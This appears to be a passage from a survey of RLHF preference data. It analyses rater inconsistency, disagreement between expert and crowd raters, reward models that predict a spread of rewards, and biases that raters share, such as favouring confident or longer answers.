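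Someone who forgets which of two unfamiliar texts they chose may still have had a preference. The explanation page showed only one response, so participants had nothing to compare it with, and some of their explanations still described the response they had originally chosen. But if people can sincerely justify a choice they didn't make, a rater's note that a response was "too long" is weak evidence that length determined the rater's choice.

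### Asking the same rater twice

The direct way to separate taste from slips is to show the same rater the same pair again, after enough time for them to forget their first answer. Let p be the probability that a particular rater chooses response A on any one occasion. If there are no ties and the first answer doesn't influence the second, the rater makes the same choice twice with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

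If 60% of votes on a comparison go to A, every rater might be unsure and pick A 60% of the time, or 60% of raters might always pick A while the other 40% always pick B. Two different raters agree 52% of the time in both cases, so one round of voting can't distinguish them, however many raters take part. Asking the same raters again can, because unsure raters repeat their earlier choice only 52% of the time, while raters with fixed preferences always repeat it.

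More generally, on any one comparison,

within-rater agreement − between-rater agreement = 2 × (variance of p across raters).

If raters who repeat a comparison agree with themselves no more often than they agree with other raters, the variance between raters is zero and the pool has no stable differences of opinion about that comparison. If they agree with themselves much more often, the raters have stable differences.

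Few preference datasets allow this calculation. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that preference datasets don't reliably include rater identities and that the same person rarely judges the same output twice.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) examined whether people like AI responses that draw on remembered facts about them. Participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response on 68% of the pairs. The rate was 74% where they had first called one response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

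If the choices on the two days were independent and there were no ties, 68% would mean that people picked their usual favourite 80% of the time. But the form allowed "about the same", so some of the other 32% may have been moves to a tie rather than reversals. Strong preferences were steadier than slight ones, which gives some support to Zhang and colleagues for not counting splits between slight preferences as diverging. However, about a quarter of the strong preferences also failed to recur.

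That 68% falls within the range of 62% to 77% that other projects report for agreement between different raters. If both figures held for the same comparisons, stable differences in taste would explain very little disagreement. But the figures come from different material, and nobody else judged these participants' pairs, so subtracting one from the other can't show how much disagreement comes from taste. Ten people are also too few to settle the question.

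*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) offers a better comparison because the same people judged the same items in two formats. The 33 annotators, recruited through a graduate computer science course, judged 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's dataset, with two annotators per pair. In one format, they rated each response from 1 to 5. In the other, at a different time and in a new order, they chose the better response or said neither was better.

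| Comparison | Same verdict | Opposite winners |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators, both choosing | 59% | 19% |
| Two annotators, both rating | 54% | 14% |
| One annotator, rating and choosing | 60% | 12% |

For ratings, the verdict is whichever response scored higher, and pairs missing from both columns are those where only one of the two verdicts was a tie. An annotator's two verdicts matched about as often as the verdicts of two different annotators who both chose between the responses. Annotators contradicted themselves somewhat less often than they contradicted each other. The 12% may include verdicts that changed because the format changed, as well as slips, so annotators might have been more consistent if they had repeated the task in the same format.

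Dsouza and Kovatchev also tested whether annotators disagreed on the same items in both formats. They called an item ambiguous if the two annotators were at least 3 points apart, which was true of about 10% of items in the rating format and 13% in the choice format. The two sets overlapped by only 25%, and the correlation between the sizes of the disagreements in the two formats was 0.2. They conclude that very few items are "universally ambiguous" and that ambiguity depends mainly on the format and the annotators.

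Settled taste does not easily explain this. If two annotators have firm and opposite views about a pair, changing the format should not remove most of their disagreement. However, the formats measure slightly different things. If one annotator marks more harshly than another, their ratings can differ widely even when both prefer the same response. With only two votes per item, chance also has a large effect on which items look ambiguous. Unrelated sets of this size would overlap by roughly 11%, so the observed 25% suggests that some items really are more contentious than others.

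Raters can also disagree with each other even when each one is consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators judged how similar two responses were. They agreed only weakly on overall similarity (alpha of 0.373), but each annotator's judgments were highly stable when the same pairs came back later in reverse order. The annotators seem to have had different but steady ideas of what makes two texts alike. Similarity isn't preference, but the result shows that low agreement can come from lasting differences between people.

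### What kind of instability

A rater's answer can change for reasons other than carelessness. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) borrow a distinction from research on opinion surveys in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. People sometimes answer a question on which they have no opinion, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. At other times they construct a preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, and those may differ the next time they are asked.

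To look for non-attitudes and constructed preferences, the researchers searched PRISM, a dataset in which people score AI responses out of 100, for cases where one person had scored an identical exchange differently. They found 44 cases with gaps of at least 15 points. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed this as a non-attitude, because a greeting gives people little to have a preference about. Another person gave 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. The researchers classed this as a constructed preference, because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. Overall, they classed 57% of the cases as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences.

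These percentages cover only cases the team selected for being inconsistent, so they don't show how often raters are inconsistent. The classification also has the same weakness as Zhang and colleagues' taxonomy, since the researchers inferred what a rater was thinking from the text the rater had seen. For example, someone who scored a greeting 10 may simply have misused the scale.

The paper's second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful a prompt is. When the same person rated two prompts that differed only in wording, the scores were more than 30 points apart in 17% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to one request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to another.

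Ghafouri and colleagues argue that such inconsistency doesn't simply average out. The less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this pattern may come from the scale. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, and random answers to very harmful prompts can only lower the average. Whatever the cause, removing inconsistent raters would change which prompts count as harmful under the human standard.

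Consistent answers on a repeat test can rule out a slip, but the paper acknowledges that they can't distinguish taste from a steady misreading of the instructions or a shared bias. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently even if the developer meant "practical". Likewise, the rater in the blood-pressure example who doesn't know that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys will prefer the longer answer each time.

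Individual preference could plausibly be the main cause of disagreement, but this is unproven. The responses do differ in the ways Zhang and colleagues describe, and people surely have different tastes in length and format. But the few studies in which people judged the same material twice suggest that a substantial part of the disagreement comes from raters who judge it differently the second time.

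### Whether reward models register disagreement

Whatever its cause, disagreement is information that a proxy could use. A reward model that has learned which responses divide people might give those responses similar scores or flag them for separate treatment. To test whether standard reward models do this, Zhang and colleagues trained several on each dataset and examined 500 held-out comparisons.

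They found that the models tend to score one response clearly higher on diverging comparisons too. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's aggregated helpfulness ratings, scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart where raters agreed on a winner, 0.86 where most called a tie, and 1.22 on diverging comparisons. On the most sharply divided comparisons, the average gap was 1.34. The paper describes the gaps on diverging comparisons as similar to those on agreed ones, which is somewhat too strong for this model, since 1.22 is about halfway between the other two averages. Still, the model's scores were further apart when raters were sharply divided than when most called a tie.

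Majority labels contribute to the problem by hiding split votes, but training on every individual vote didn't solve it. Even a perfect model of this kind would still be limited because it gives each response only one number. If two responses get the same number, everyone may find them equally good, or half the raters may love one and half the other.

LLM judges behaved in much the same way. On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner in 73.8% of diverging comparisons and 73.1% of those on which raters agreed. When raters were split over whether a model should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge favoured compliance in 68% of cases and refusal in 18%. A model that refuses whenever some users would want a refusal would therefore lose points, even though the human votes don't clearly support either side.

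Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied the same question with many more votes per item. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time", and 25 votes on each of 500 pairs. They compared the average human ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four LLM judges. These scores correlated substantially less with the human averages on the items that divided raters most.

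Some of that drop would occur even if the proxies were equally good on every item. When raters disagree widely about a response, its average rating tends to fall near the middle of the scale, so contested responses have similar averages and a proxy has less variation to predict. Their averages are also less precise, because the mean of 25 ratings is less certain when the ratings are more spread out. The study therefore gives good evidence that a proxy's overall correlation with people overstates how well it ranks contested responses, but weaker evidence that disagreement itself makes the proxy less accurate.

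### Rewards with a mean and a spread

To represent disagreement, Zhang and colleagues trained a model that predicts two numbers for each response, a mean reward μ and a standard deviation σ. The idea is that different raters would give the response different rewards, and that these follow a normal distribution. For responses A and B, the difference in reward then has mean μ_A − μ_B and variance

σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B.

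The last term is there because a rater who likes one of two similar responses will probably like the other. During training, the team set the correlation ρ according to the share of raters who called a tie.

The model predicts votes by dividing this distribution at fixed points. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training adjusts the means and spreads so that the predicted share of each kind of vote matches the actual share.

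Suppose two responses have the same mean reward. If the difference in their rewards has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of raters will call a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts 20% ties and a significant preference from 23% of raters on each side. A model with one number per response would make the same prediction in both cases.

The team measured success with AUROC, here the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen diverging comparison as more contested than a randomly chosen one on which raters agreed. Guessing gives 0.5. For ordinary reward models, the researchers treated a small gap between the scores of the two responses as a sign of disagreement. On MultiPref, a model trained on majority labels had an AUROC of 0.458, slightly worse than guessing. The new model reached 0.615, while its accuracy at predicting preferences was essentially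 unchanged at 66%.

On HelpSteer2 the same method reached only 0.582. A variant that predicts how many raters will give each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.648 but predicted preferences slightly less accurately. These are clear improvements over models that can't detect disagreement at all, but a model with an AUROC of 0.615 still gets the order wrong in almost four out of ten such pairings.

The researchers then used the second model to look for divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by an LLM judge. Of the 50 prompts it ranked as most divisive, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and 8 were underspecified. The team recommends removing such prompts from general tests of capability. Results would then depend less on the judge's preferences, but the benchmark would also provide less information about how models handle requests on which users want different things.

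A later paper identifies a mathematical obstacle to learning the spread. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show that records of which response won can't determine it. If rewards are normally distributed and independent, the probability that A beats B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by ten leaves this probability unchanged, so the votes fit both versions equally well. The fixed cut-offs used by Zhang and colleagues avoid this particular problem, but they require raters to record ties or the strength of their preferences.

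Fang and colleagues propose solving this by adding two labels for each response, one for whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and one for whether it exceeds a high threshold. If the thresholds are −1 and 1, a response with an 84% chance of passing the first and a 16% chance of passing the second must have a mean quality of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the chances are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2.

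In their experiments, the threshold labels came from an existing reward model or from LLM judges, because preference datasets rarely include such labels from people. With labels from one of the judges, a small model trained on MultiPref rose from 71.7% to 80.4% accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench but fell slightly on a second benchmark, PPE-P, from 59.3% to 58.2%. PPE-P results improved with some other training datasets. Some of the gain may come from the judge's extra information about quality rather than from a better account of disagreement. Neither accuracy figure measures whether people are divided when the model predicts a large spread.

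Even an accurate spread would not show why raters disagree. Raters with opposite tastes and raters who keep changing their minds can produce the same distribution of votes, and the threshold labels don't show whether a rater would vote the same way again. To train a model to distinguish these two cases, a developer would need to collect repeat judgments from the same raters.

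## Experts compared with crowd workers

Hiring experts is an obvious remedy if crowd workers miss errors or change their minds. Experts give different verdicts from crowd workers when the task involves checking facts, applying a professional framework or judging literary prose. The evidence for a difference is weaker on general requests to AI assistants, because two pairs of raters from the same pool would also contradict each other fairly often.

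### Who counts as an expert

Researchers use "expert" for several kinds of people. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) describes MultiPref's experts as people with a graduate degree in the relevant domain. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) recruited experts with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, but had them judge questions that needed no specialist knowledge. MT-Bench, a benchmark for chat assistants, has votes from recruited experts and from its own authors. The experts in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), a study of literary writing, were writers trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes.

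Different kinds of experts have different advantages over crowd workers. A chemist may know that an answer about chemistry is wrong, a benchmark's author knows the purpose of each question, and a graduate with no relevant training may just read more carefully. A finding about one kind of expert may therefore not apply to another.

### Two pools on the same comparisons

MultiPref is unusual because two experts and two crowd workers judged each of its 10,461 comparisons. Its creators assumed that raters within each group would not vary. Jha (2026) tested that assumption in *Whose Gold?*, a preprint by a single independent researcher, and found that the two experts on a comparison disagreed 50.1% of the time. This fits the low kappa that Zhang and colleagues found for the whole dataset.

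With only two votes per pool, a split vote has no majority, so the result depends on a tie rule. Suppose the experts vote A and B while both crowd workers vote B. A rule that ranks A above B makes the expert label A, and the two pools now have opposite winners. A rule that turns every split into a tie gives the experts no winner at all. Jha tried several rules on the same votes:

| Label for a split pair | Pools have different labels | Pools have opposite winners |
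|---|---|---|
| A if either rater chose it, then B, then tie | 44.9% | 29.8% |
| A if either rater chose it, then tie, then B | 49.8% | 16.8% |
| B if either rater chose it, then tie, then A | 36.6% | 9.4% |
| Always a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% |
| None: leave the comparison out | 23.6% | 9.2% |

The main analysis uses the last row, which needs no tie rule. It covers the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too. The experts and the crowd workers gave different labels on 23.6% of these. They chose opposite winners on 9.2%, and on 14.4% one pair called a tie while the other picked a winner.

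Jha calls 9.2% a floor, because comparisons with two unanimous pairs are probably easier than the rest. But the 2.5% in the row above comes from the same reversals, about 265 of them, divided by all 10,461 comparisons instead of the 2,885 used for the 9.2%.

### What one pool would do by itself

A reversal rate of 9.2% is evidence about expertise only if two pairs from the same pool would contradict each other less often. Suppose that one response in every comparison is better, and that every rater, expert or not, picks it 84% of the time. Two raters then agree on 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of comparisons, a typical rate for two-option choices. When two raters agree, the probability that they are right is

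0.84² / (0.84² + 0.16²) = 0.965.

Two unanimous pairs therefore pick opposite winners with probability 2 × 0.965 × 0.035 = 6.8%. On these assumptions, about three-quarters of the 9.2% would occur even if experts and crowd workers were interchangeable.

This calculation does not allow for ties, but some of the 2,885 comparisons include them. Excluding the 14.4% of comparisons that exactly one pair called a tie raises the observed reversal rate to at least 10.7%, so expertise could account for somewhat more of the reversals.

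The baseline could also be too low, because it treats all comparisons as equally hard. If everyone picked the same winner on 46% of comparisons and picked at random on the other 54%, two raters would still agree 73% of the time overall, but two pairs of raters would contradict each other on 11.3% of the comparisons where both pairs are unanimous. That would account for every reversal in the data without any difference between the pools.

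Jha found that the pools' labels differed about as often when the two models were close in overall quality (48%) as when they were far apart (51%). This is weak evidence that the disagreement isn't mostly noise. Noise should cause more disagreement between similar responses, but a model that is better on average will still often write an answer no better than the other's.

MT-Bench gives some reason to doubt that expertise is the main cause of the disagreement. On 246 items, its authors were unanimous among themselves, as were its recruited experts, but the two groups chose opposite winners on 8.5% of these items, or about 21. Neither group consisted of crowd workers, yet they contradicted each other almost as often as MultiPref's experts and crowd workers did. The comparison is loose because 21 items is a small number and the two studies used different questions.

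MultiPref's votes could provide a more direct test of whether experts and crowd workers differ. If expertise makes no difference, then when the four raters split two against two, the two experts should agree a third of the time, because each is equally likely to side with any of the other three raters. A share well above a third would show that the pools differ, but Jha doesn't report it.

### Rankings of models

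Despite the reversals, Jha found that ranking the six models in MultiPref by win rate gave the same order with expert labels as with crowd labels, as it did for the six models in MT-Bench. A win rate averages over many comparisons, so reversals that favour a model largely cancel those that count against it. Among the tie rules in the table, only the one that prefers A, then a tie, then B changed the order in MultiPref. Jha considers this an artefact, because the labels favour B over A by 1.78 to 1.

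The models' ranking stayed the same when crowd workers replaced experts, but this was partly luck. The switch changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Two of the models were only 0.8 points apart, and Jha estimates a 38% chance that they would swap places.

Jha then estimates that changing the pool would have an 86% chance of altering a ranking of ten models. Jha assumes the models are spread evenly over the same range of win rates, which puts neighbours 2.2 points apart. The difference between two models' shifts has a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so each neighbouring pair has about a 20% chance of swapping. The chance that all nine pairs keep their order is about 14%.

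The figure of 0.86 is rough, because the method behind it may overestimate the risk. Jha checks the method by noting that it gives 28% for six evenly spaced models, the same as resampling the real data. But the six real models aren't evenly spaced, and with their actual gaps the method gives roughly 60%, so the match seems to be a coincidence. Rankings do still become more fragile as more models fall within the same range.

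The shifts in win rate may be better evidence of a difference between the pools than the reversals are. If each model appears in a third of the comparisons, chance differences between two sets of labels would move its win rate by about 1 point, less than the 1.9 points observed. However, there are only six models, and the tie rule may have contributed to the shifts.

### Do LLM judges side with the crowd?

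A developer who validates an LLM judge relies on individual labels, so reversals matter even when they cancel out in a ranking. Jha ran three open-weight judges on 2,500 MultiPref comparisons each, showing every pair of responses in both orders. All three judges agreed more often with the crowd's label than with the experts' on comparisons where they gave the same verdict in both orders, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 points.

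These figures leave out comparisons on which a judge gave contradictory answers. The estimate Jha chose in advance includes them and gives smaller differences of 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, two of which are compatible with zero. All three judges still lean towards the crowd, but by an uncertain amount.

If a judge agrees more with crowd workers than with experts, it may share the crowd's preferences, or the experts' labels may be noisier, which would reduce any judge's agreement with them. Suppose a judge picks the better response 75% of the time, the crowd's labels are right 88% of the time and the experts' labels 80%. If their errors are independent, the judge agrees with the crowd on 0.75 × 0.88 + 0.25 × 0.12 = 69% of comparisons, and with the experts on 65%. The 4-point gap comes entirely from the experts' noisier labels.

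This would require experts to disagree more than crowd workers do. Jha doesn't report how often the crowd workers disagreed, but the other figures can be used to estimate a maximum for their agreement. The experts agreed with each other on about 5,220 comparisons, and the crowd workers agreed on 2,885 of those, or 55%. Crowd workers probably agree less often on the comparisons that divided the experts, so their overall agreement is unlikely to exceed 55%. The experts' rate was 49.9%, so the gap is probably 5 points at most. In the simple model above, a 5-point gap would produce a lean of about 2 points. Noise in the expert labels could therefore explain much of the smaller estimates but not most of the larger ones.

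Jha first proposed a related explanation and then withdrew it. If noise in the labels causes the lean, a more reliable judge should have a larger lean, since a judge that guesses agrees equally with both pools. The results seemed to show the opposite: the judge with a 6.9-point lean reversed its verdict on 44.6% of comparisons when the responses swapped positions, while the judges with leans of 5.2 and 3.7 points reversed theirs on 24.5% and 23.7%.

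The withdrawal may have been premature. Three judges are too few to establish a trend, and each lean has a margin of error of about 3 points. The trend also disappears in the estimate chosen in advance, where the least consistent judge has the middle value. Jha suggests instead that the judges may have learned crowd workers' preferences from their training data, but could not test this without knowing where the data came from. Until someone settles the question, researchers who report that a judge "agrees with humans" 75% of the time should specify which humans, as Jha recommends.

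### Factual errors

Experts have a clearer advantage when the better answer depends on facts. Wu and Aji had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways, varying the length, the number of factual errors and the quality of the English. They edited the answers by hand where GPT-4 hadn't followed instructions. One answer with major errors recommends ten cups of coffee a day for stress. They then collected comparisons from 377 crowd workers and 20 experts, and calculated an Elo rating for each kind of answer. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1 that the higher-rated kind is preferred.

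Crowd workers rated long answers with several major errors higher (1025) than short correct ones (970), which implies that the long, wrong answer would win about 58% of the time. Experts rated the long answers 892 and the short ones 1029, which implies that the short, correct answer would win 69% of the time. If both answers were long, the correct one would win 59% of the time with crowd workers and 83% with experts.

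The experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, about 33 for each kind of answer, so the 69% figure is imprecise. But the 270-point gap between their ratings of long correct answers and long wrong ones is unlikely to be due to chance.

Most of the crowd workers probably had not noticed the errors. Wu and Aji collected separate ratings for accuracy to check whether the workers had noticed the errors but cared more about length. The workers rated short answers with major errors at 955 for accuracy, nearly the same as the 963 they gave short correct answers. As in the blood-pressure example, adding more raters like them would not help.

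Because the questions needed no specialist knowledge, the experts probably did better because they took more care. They spent about two minutes on each comparison, whereas crowd workers could answer after 20 seconds. Crowd workers might have done as well with more time or with instructions to look up each claim. Both groups were biased toward longer answers.

### Empathy

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared the two pools on a subject where there is no fact to look up. Three experts and a varying number of crowd workers rated 200 text conversations in which one person shares a problem and another offers support. The raters answered 21 questions drawn from four frameworks, such as how far the supporter validated the other person's emotions. The median weighted kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts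 but 0.33 between the crowd and the experts' median rating. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowd, but the detailed results support 0.33.)

Crowd workers also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, the supporter replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats one person's trouble as something everybody feels. Of the four crowd workers whose reactions the paper describes, only one agreed. The other three thought the reply validated the person's emotions, encouraged them to say more or showed understanding.

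Using more crowd workers did not close the gap with experts. Conversations in one set typically had three crowd ratings each, and the average of those ratings still agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with each other. In another set, an hour of training didn't bring crowd workers up to the experts' level. In *PO-EMO* (2020), an older study of emotions in poetry, agreement with experts rose steadily as the researchers combined annotations from more crowd workers, but with ten workers kappa was still only 0.24, compared with 0.70 among the experts. Averaging also won't remove a tendency to rate generously that most crowd workers share.

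It is harder to tell whether the experts were right. One framework measures how understood, accepted or cared for a reply would make the recipient feel, which the recipients had also rated themselves. On six of its nine measures, crowd ratings matched the recipients' ratings better than expert ratings did, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11. Kumar and colleagues caution that crowd workers and recipients may both inflate their ratings because generosity seems more socially acceptable, so their ratings would match even if the crowd didn't understand the recipients better.

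That caution is reasonable, but a developer who wants users to feel understood has more reason to use the users' own reports than an expert's opinion of what they should feel. Experts' ratings would be the better standard for a developer who wants a system to follow professional guidelines, for example by not giving unsolicited advice.

### Literary writing

The sharpest contrast between trained and untrained raters comes from Chakrabarty and colleagues. They had MFA-trained writers and three AI models write excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors. Then 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers recruited online compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which.

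When the AI models worked only from a prompt, the two groups reached opposite verdicts on writing quality. Trained readers chose the AI excerpt about 27% of the time and general readers about 57%, as calculated from the paper's odds ratios. After the team fine-tuned ChatGPT separately on individual authors' complete works, trained readers chose the AI excerpt 58% of the time and general readers 70%.

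A proxy that correctly predicted general readers' choices in the first experiment would therefore score poorly if a developer validated it against trained readers. Both groups judged the same kind of material under the same conditions, so the first experiment's result is stronger evidence that the pools differ than the reversals in MultiPref are.

Trained readers also agreed with each other more. Their kappa for the quality of prompted writing was 0.41, compared with 0.08 among general readers. The general readers' 57% therefore reflects a slight average preference among people who often disagreed, while the trained readers came closer to sharing a standard.

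That common standard may partly reflect the norms of writing programmes. The MFA-trained readers had also written the human excerpts, although nobody judged their own. They tended to reject prompted text that detection software rated as likely to be AI-generated, and clichés explained part of this effect. After fine-tuning, the software flagged 3% of the AI excerpts, down from 97%, and trained readers came to prefer them. Their earlier preference for human writing was therefore a response to a particular style of AI prose and did not extend to all AI writing.

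Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, studied what different readers value. They collected 1,471 stories and the judgments of 101 readers from five earlier datasets, and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length and changes in emotional tone. For each reader, they trained a model to predict which of two stories the reader would prefer, then examined which features the model relied on. The readers fell into two groups. One, mostly lay readers, gave more weight to readability and richness of language, while the other, mostly experts, gave more weight to the development of themes, rhetorical variety and emotional movement.

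This could explain why experts and lay readers disagree. But each of the five datasets has only one kind of reader, so the two groups judged different stories. A feature may seem important to experts only because it varied more among the stories they read. To rule this out, researchers would need to repeat the analysis with both groups reading the same stories.

### Disagreement among experts

Replacing a crowd with experts doesn't produce a single standard, because experts also disagree with each other. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts from language-technology research and the IT industry. The experts scored business proposals that AI systems had generated from patents, on qualities such as innovativeness and market size. About three months later, they scored some of the proposals again. Only 37.5% of the scores were unchanged, while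 37.5% rose by a point and 25% fell by a point. Lin, Hirota and colleagues don't report how many scores this covers, but all three percentages are multiples of one-eighth, so there may have been as few as eight.

Lin and colleagues also argue that the experts had different styles of judgment, because a language model imitated some of them much better than others. Given no examples, the model gave exactly the same score as one expert 34% of the time, but matched another only 2% of the time. This evidence is indirect, because a model that tends to give a 4 will often match an expert who does the same, even if the two rank the proposals differently.

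The team next gave the model each expert's written criteria, using a technique for editing what a model knows. For seven of the nine experts, the model's imitation was worse with the criteria than with a description of the expert's background alone. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely on knowledge they can't fully put into words. Or the technique, which researchers developed mainly for editing facts, may not work well for criteria. Some experts may also have been rationalising, since they described their criteria after scoring the proposals.

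The empathy study provides better evidence about why experts disagree. On one set of conversations, the median kappa between experts was 0.76 for whether a reply tried to explore the person's experiences and feelings, but 0.29 for whether it communicated an understanding of them. Kumar and colleagues point out that questions and advice are visible in the text, while raters have to infer whether someone has shown understanding. The experts rated the same conversations on both questions, so their qualifications can't explain the difference. To measure a quality like understanding, a developer may gain more by asking a clearer question than by finding better-qualified raters.

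## Biases that raters share

Raters can agree closely and still be wrong if most of them make the same mistake for the same reason. A model can learn well from labels with many random mistakes, but it can learn to exploit a mistake that raters make predictably.

### Why extra raters don't remove a bias

Suppose an answer deserves a score of T and each rater gives it T + b + e. The bias b is the same for everyone. The error e differs from rater to rater, averages zero across the pool and has variance σ². If the individual errors are independent, averaging n raters divides their variance by n, so the expected squared error of the average is

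b² + σ²/n.

Suppose raters score confident answers 1 point too high on average, and their individual errors around that bias have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The expected squared error of their average score is 3.25 with one rater, 1.25 with nine and 1.002 with a thousand. Nine raters remove most of the random error, but no number of raters gets the total below 1, because averaging doesn't remove a bias they share.

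The spread of the raters' scores can be used to estimate σ² but not b, because b shifts every score equally. Kappa and other agreement statistics have the same limitation. To estimate b, a developer has to compare the scores with something outside the pool, such as verified facts.

Votes behave a little differently, because a majority can absorb a mild bias. If a bias lowers each rater's accuracy on some class of comparisons from 85% to 60%, a majority of nine is still right 73% of the time. Once individual accuracy falls below 50%, as in the blood-pressure example, voting makes the labels worse. If each rater is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right with probability

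3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 35%,

and a majority of nine is right 27% of the time.

Overall accuracy can hide a bias that raters share. Suppose raters are right 85% of the time on four-fifths of a dataset but only 40% of the time on the remaining fifth, where the worse answer sounds more confident. Across the whole dataset, single votes are right 76% of the time and majority votes of nine raters are right 85% of the time, so collecting more votes seems to have worked. But the biased fifth accounts for half of the errors in the single votes and 97% of the errors in the majority labels. Voting removes most of the scattered mistakes, so the errors that remain mostly follow a pattern that a reward model can learn.

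### Confident wording

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone makes factual errors harder to notice. They gave five language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, like someone unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, like an expert. Crowd workers marked errors in the outputs, and the researchers checked a subset themselves. The models are now old, but the study's design separates tone from content better than most.

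| Instruction to the model | Outputs with factual errors, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they found the fewest errors in the assertive outputs, where the researchers found the most. Measured against the researchers' counts, they missed about nine in ten errors in assertive outputs and four in ten in cautious ones.

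The percentages in the researchers' column are consistent with 6 errors in 48 cautious outputs and 14 in 57 assertive ones. These counts are small enough that the difference could be chance, so the assertive outputs may not have contained more errors. Cautious outputs also tended to be shorter, which left less room for false claims. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is much too large to be chance, but the researchers knew what they were testing and may have looked harder for errors.

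Inattention doesn't explain the result well. In another part of the study, Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired a response with one that answered a different prompt. Crowd workers gave the misplaced response a lower rating more than 97% of the time. They also marked it as less factual, although answering the wrong question doesn't make a claim false. The researchers suspect that raters form a general impression first and let it influence how they judge particular errors. If so, asking about helpfulness and safety separately, as *Safe RLHF* did, won't necessarily make the two answers independent.

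Crowd workers agreed fairly well on whether a response contained factual errors, scoring 0.64 on a chance-corrected scale. This was well below their agreement on refusals (0.94) but high enough to pass many quality checks. However, raters also agree that a response has no errors when most of them overlook the same ones.

Even the errors that crowd workers noticed had little effect on overall ratings. Hosking and colleagues had one group mark errors in 900 outputs and another score the same outputs for quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most. Factual errors and misstatements of what the user had written lowered it much less. A proxy trained on such scores would therefore learn little about accuracy, even if every rater were careful.

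The rating form can make some difference. Overall scores tracked errors more closely when the same person had looked for errors before giving a score. Asking about errors probably helps raters catch the ones they can see when prompted, but not the ones that a confident tone has already hidden.

### Length, format and order

Hosking and colleagues found that ratings rose with length until responses began to repeat themselves. This alone isn't evidence of bias, because a longer answer may be more useful. *Style Over Substance* provides better evidence, since crowd workers in that study preferred long answers with major errors to short correct ones. Hosking and colleagues also cite a study of programming questions in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. That study's researchers attributed the preference to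 ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style.

Formatting is harder to classify. Zhang and colleagues listed it among the causes of many contested comparisons, so raters don't all have the same taste in headings and lists. In the formula above, the pool's average taste for headings belongs to b, and each rater's difference from that average belongs to e. If most raters like headings and some dislike them, extra votes will cancel the differences, but the average preference for headings will remain.

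That average liking is a bias if the score T is meant to measure which answer is more accurate, but it is part of the result if T is meant to measure which answer people enjoy reading. The same is true of length, but not of factual errors that raters would have penalised had they noticed them.

The order in which raters see two responses should not affect which one they prefer. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators favoured the second response about 5 percentage points more often than the first. If the order was random, this gap reflects a bias towards whichever response comes second.

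Suppose response A's reward is 0.3 higher than response B's, and raters favour whichever response they see second by 0.5. Under the preference formula from the introduction, 57% of raters would choose A without this bias. If everyone sees A first, only 45% choose it, and the majority label is wrong. If half of the raters see B first instead, 57% of all raters choose A again. Randomising the order for each rater turns the shared bias into random error, and is easier than any available remedy for biases about length or tone.

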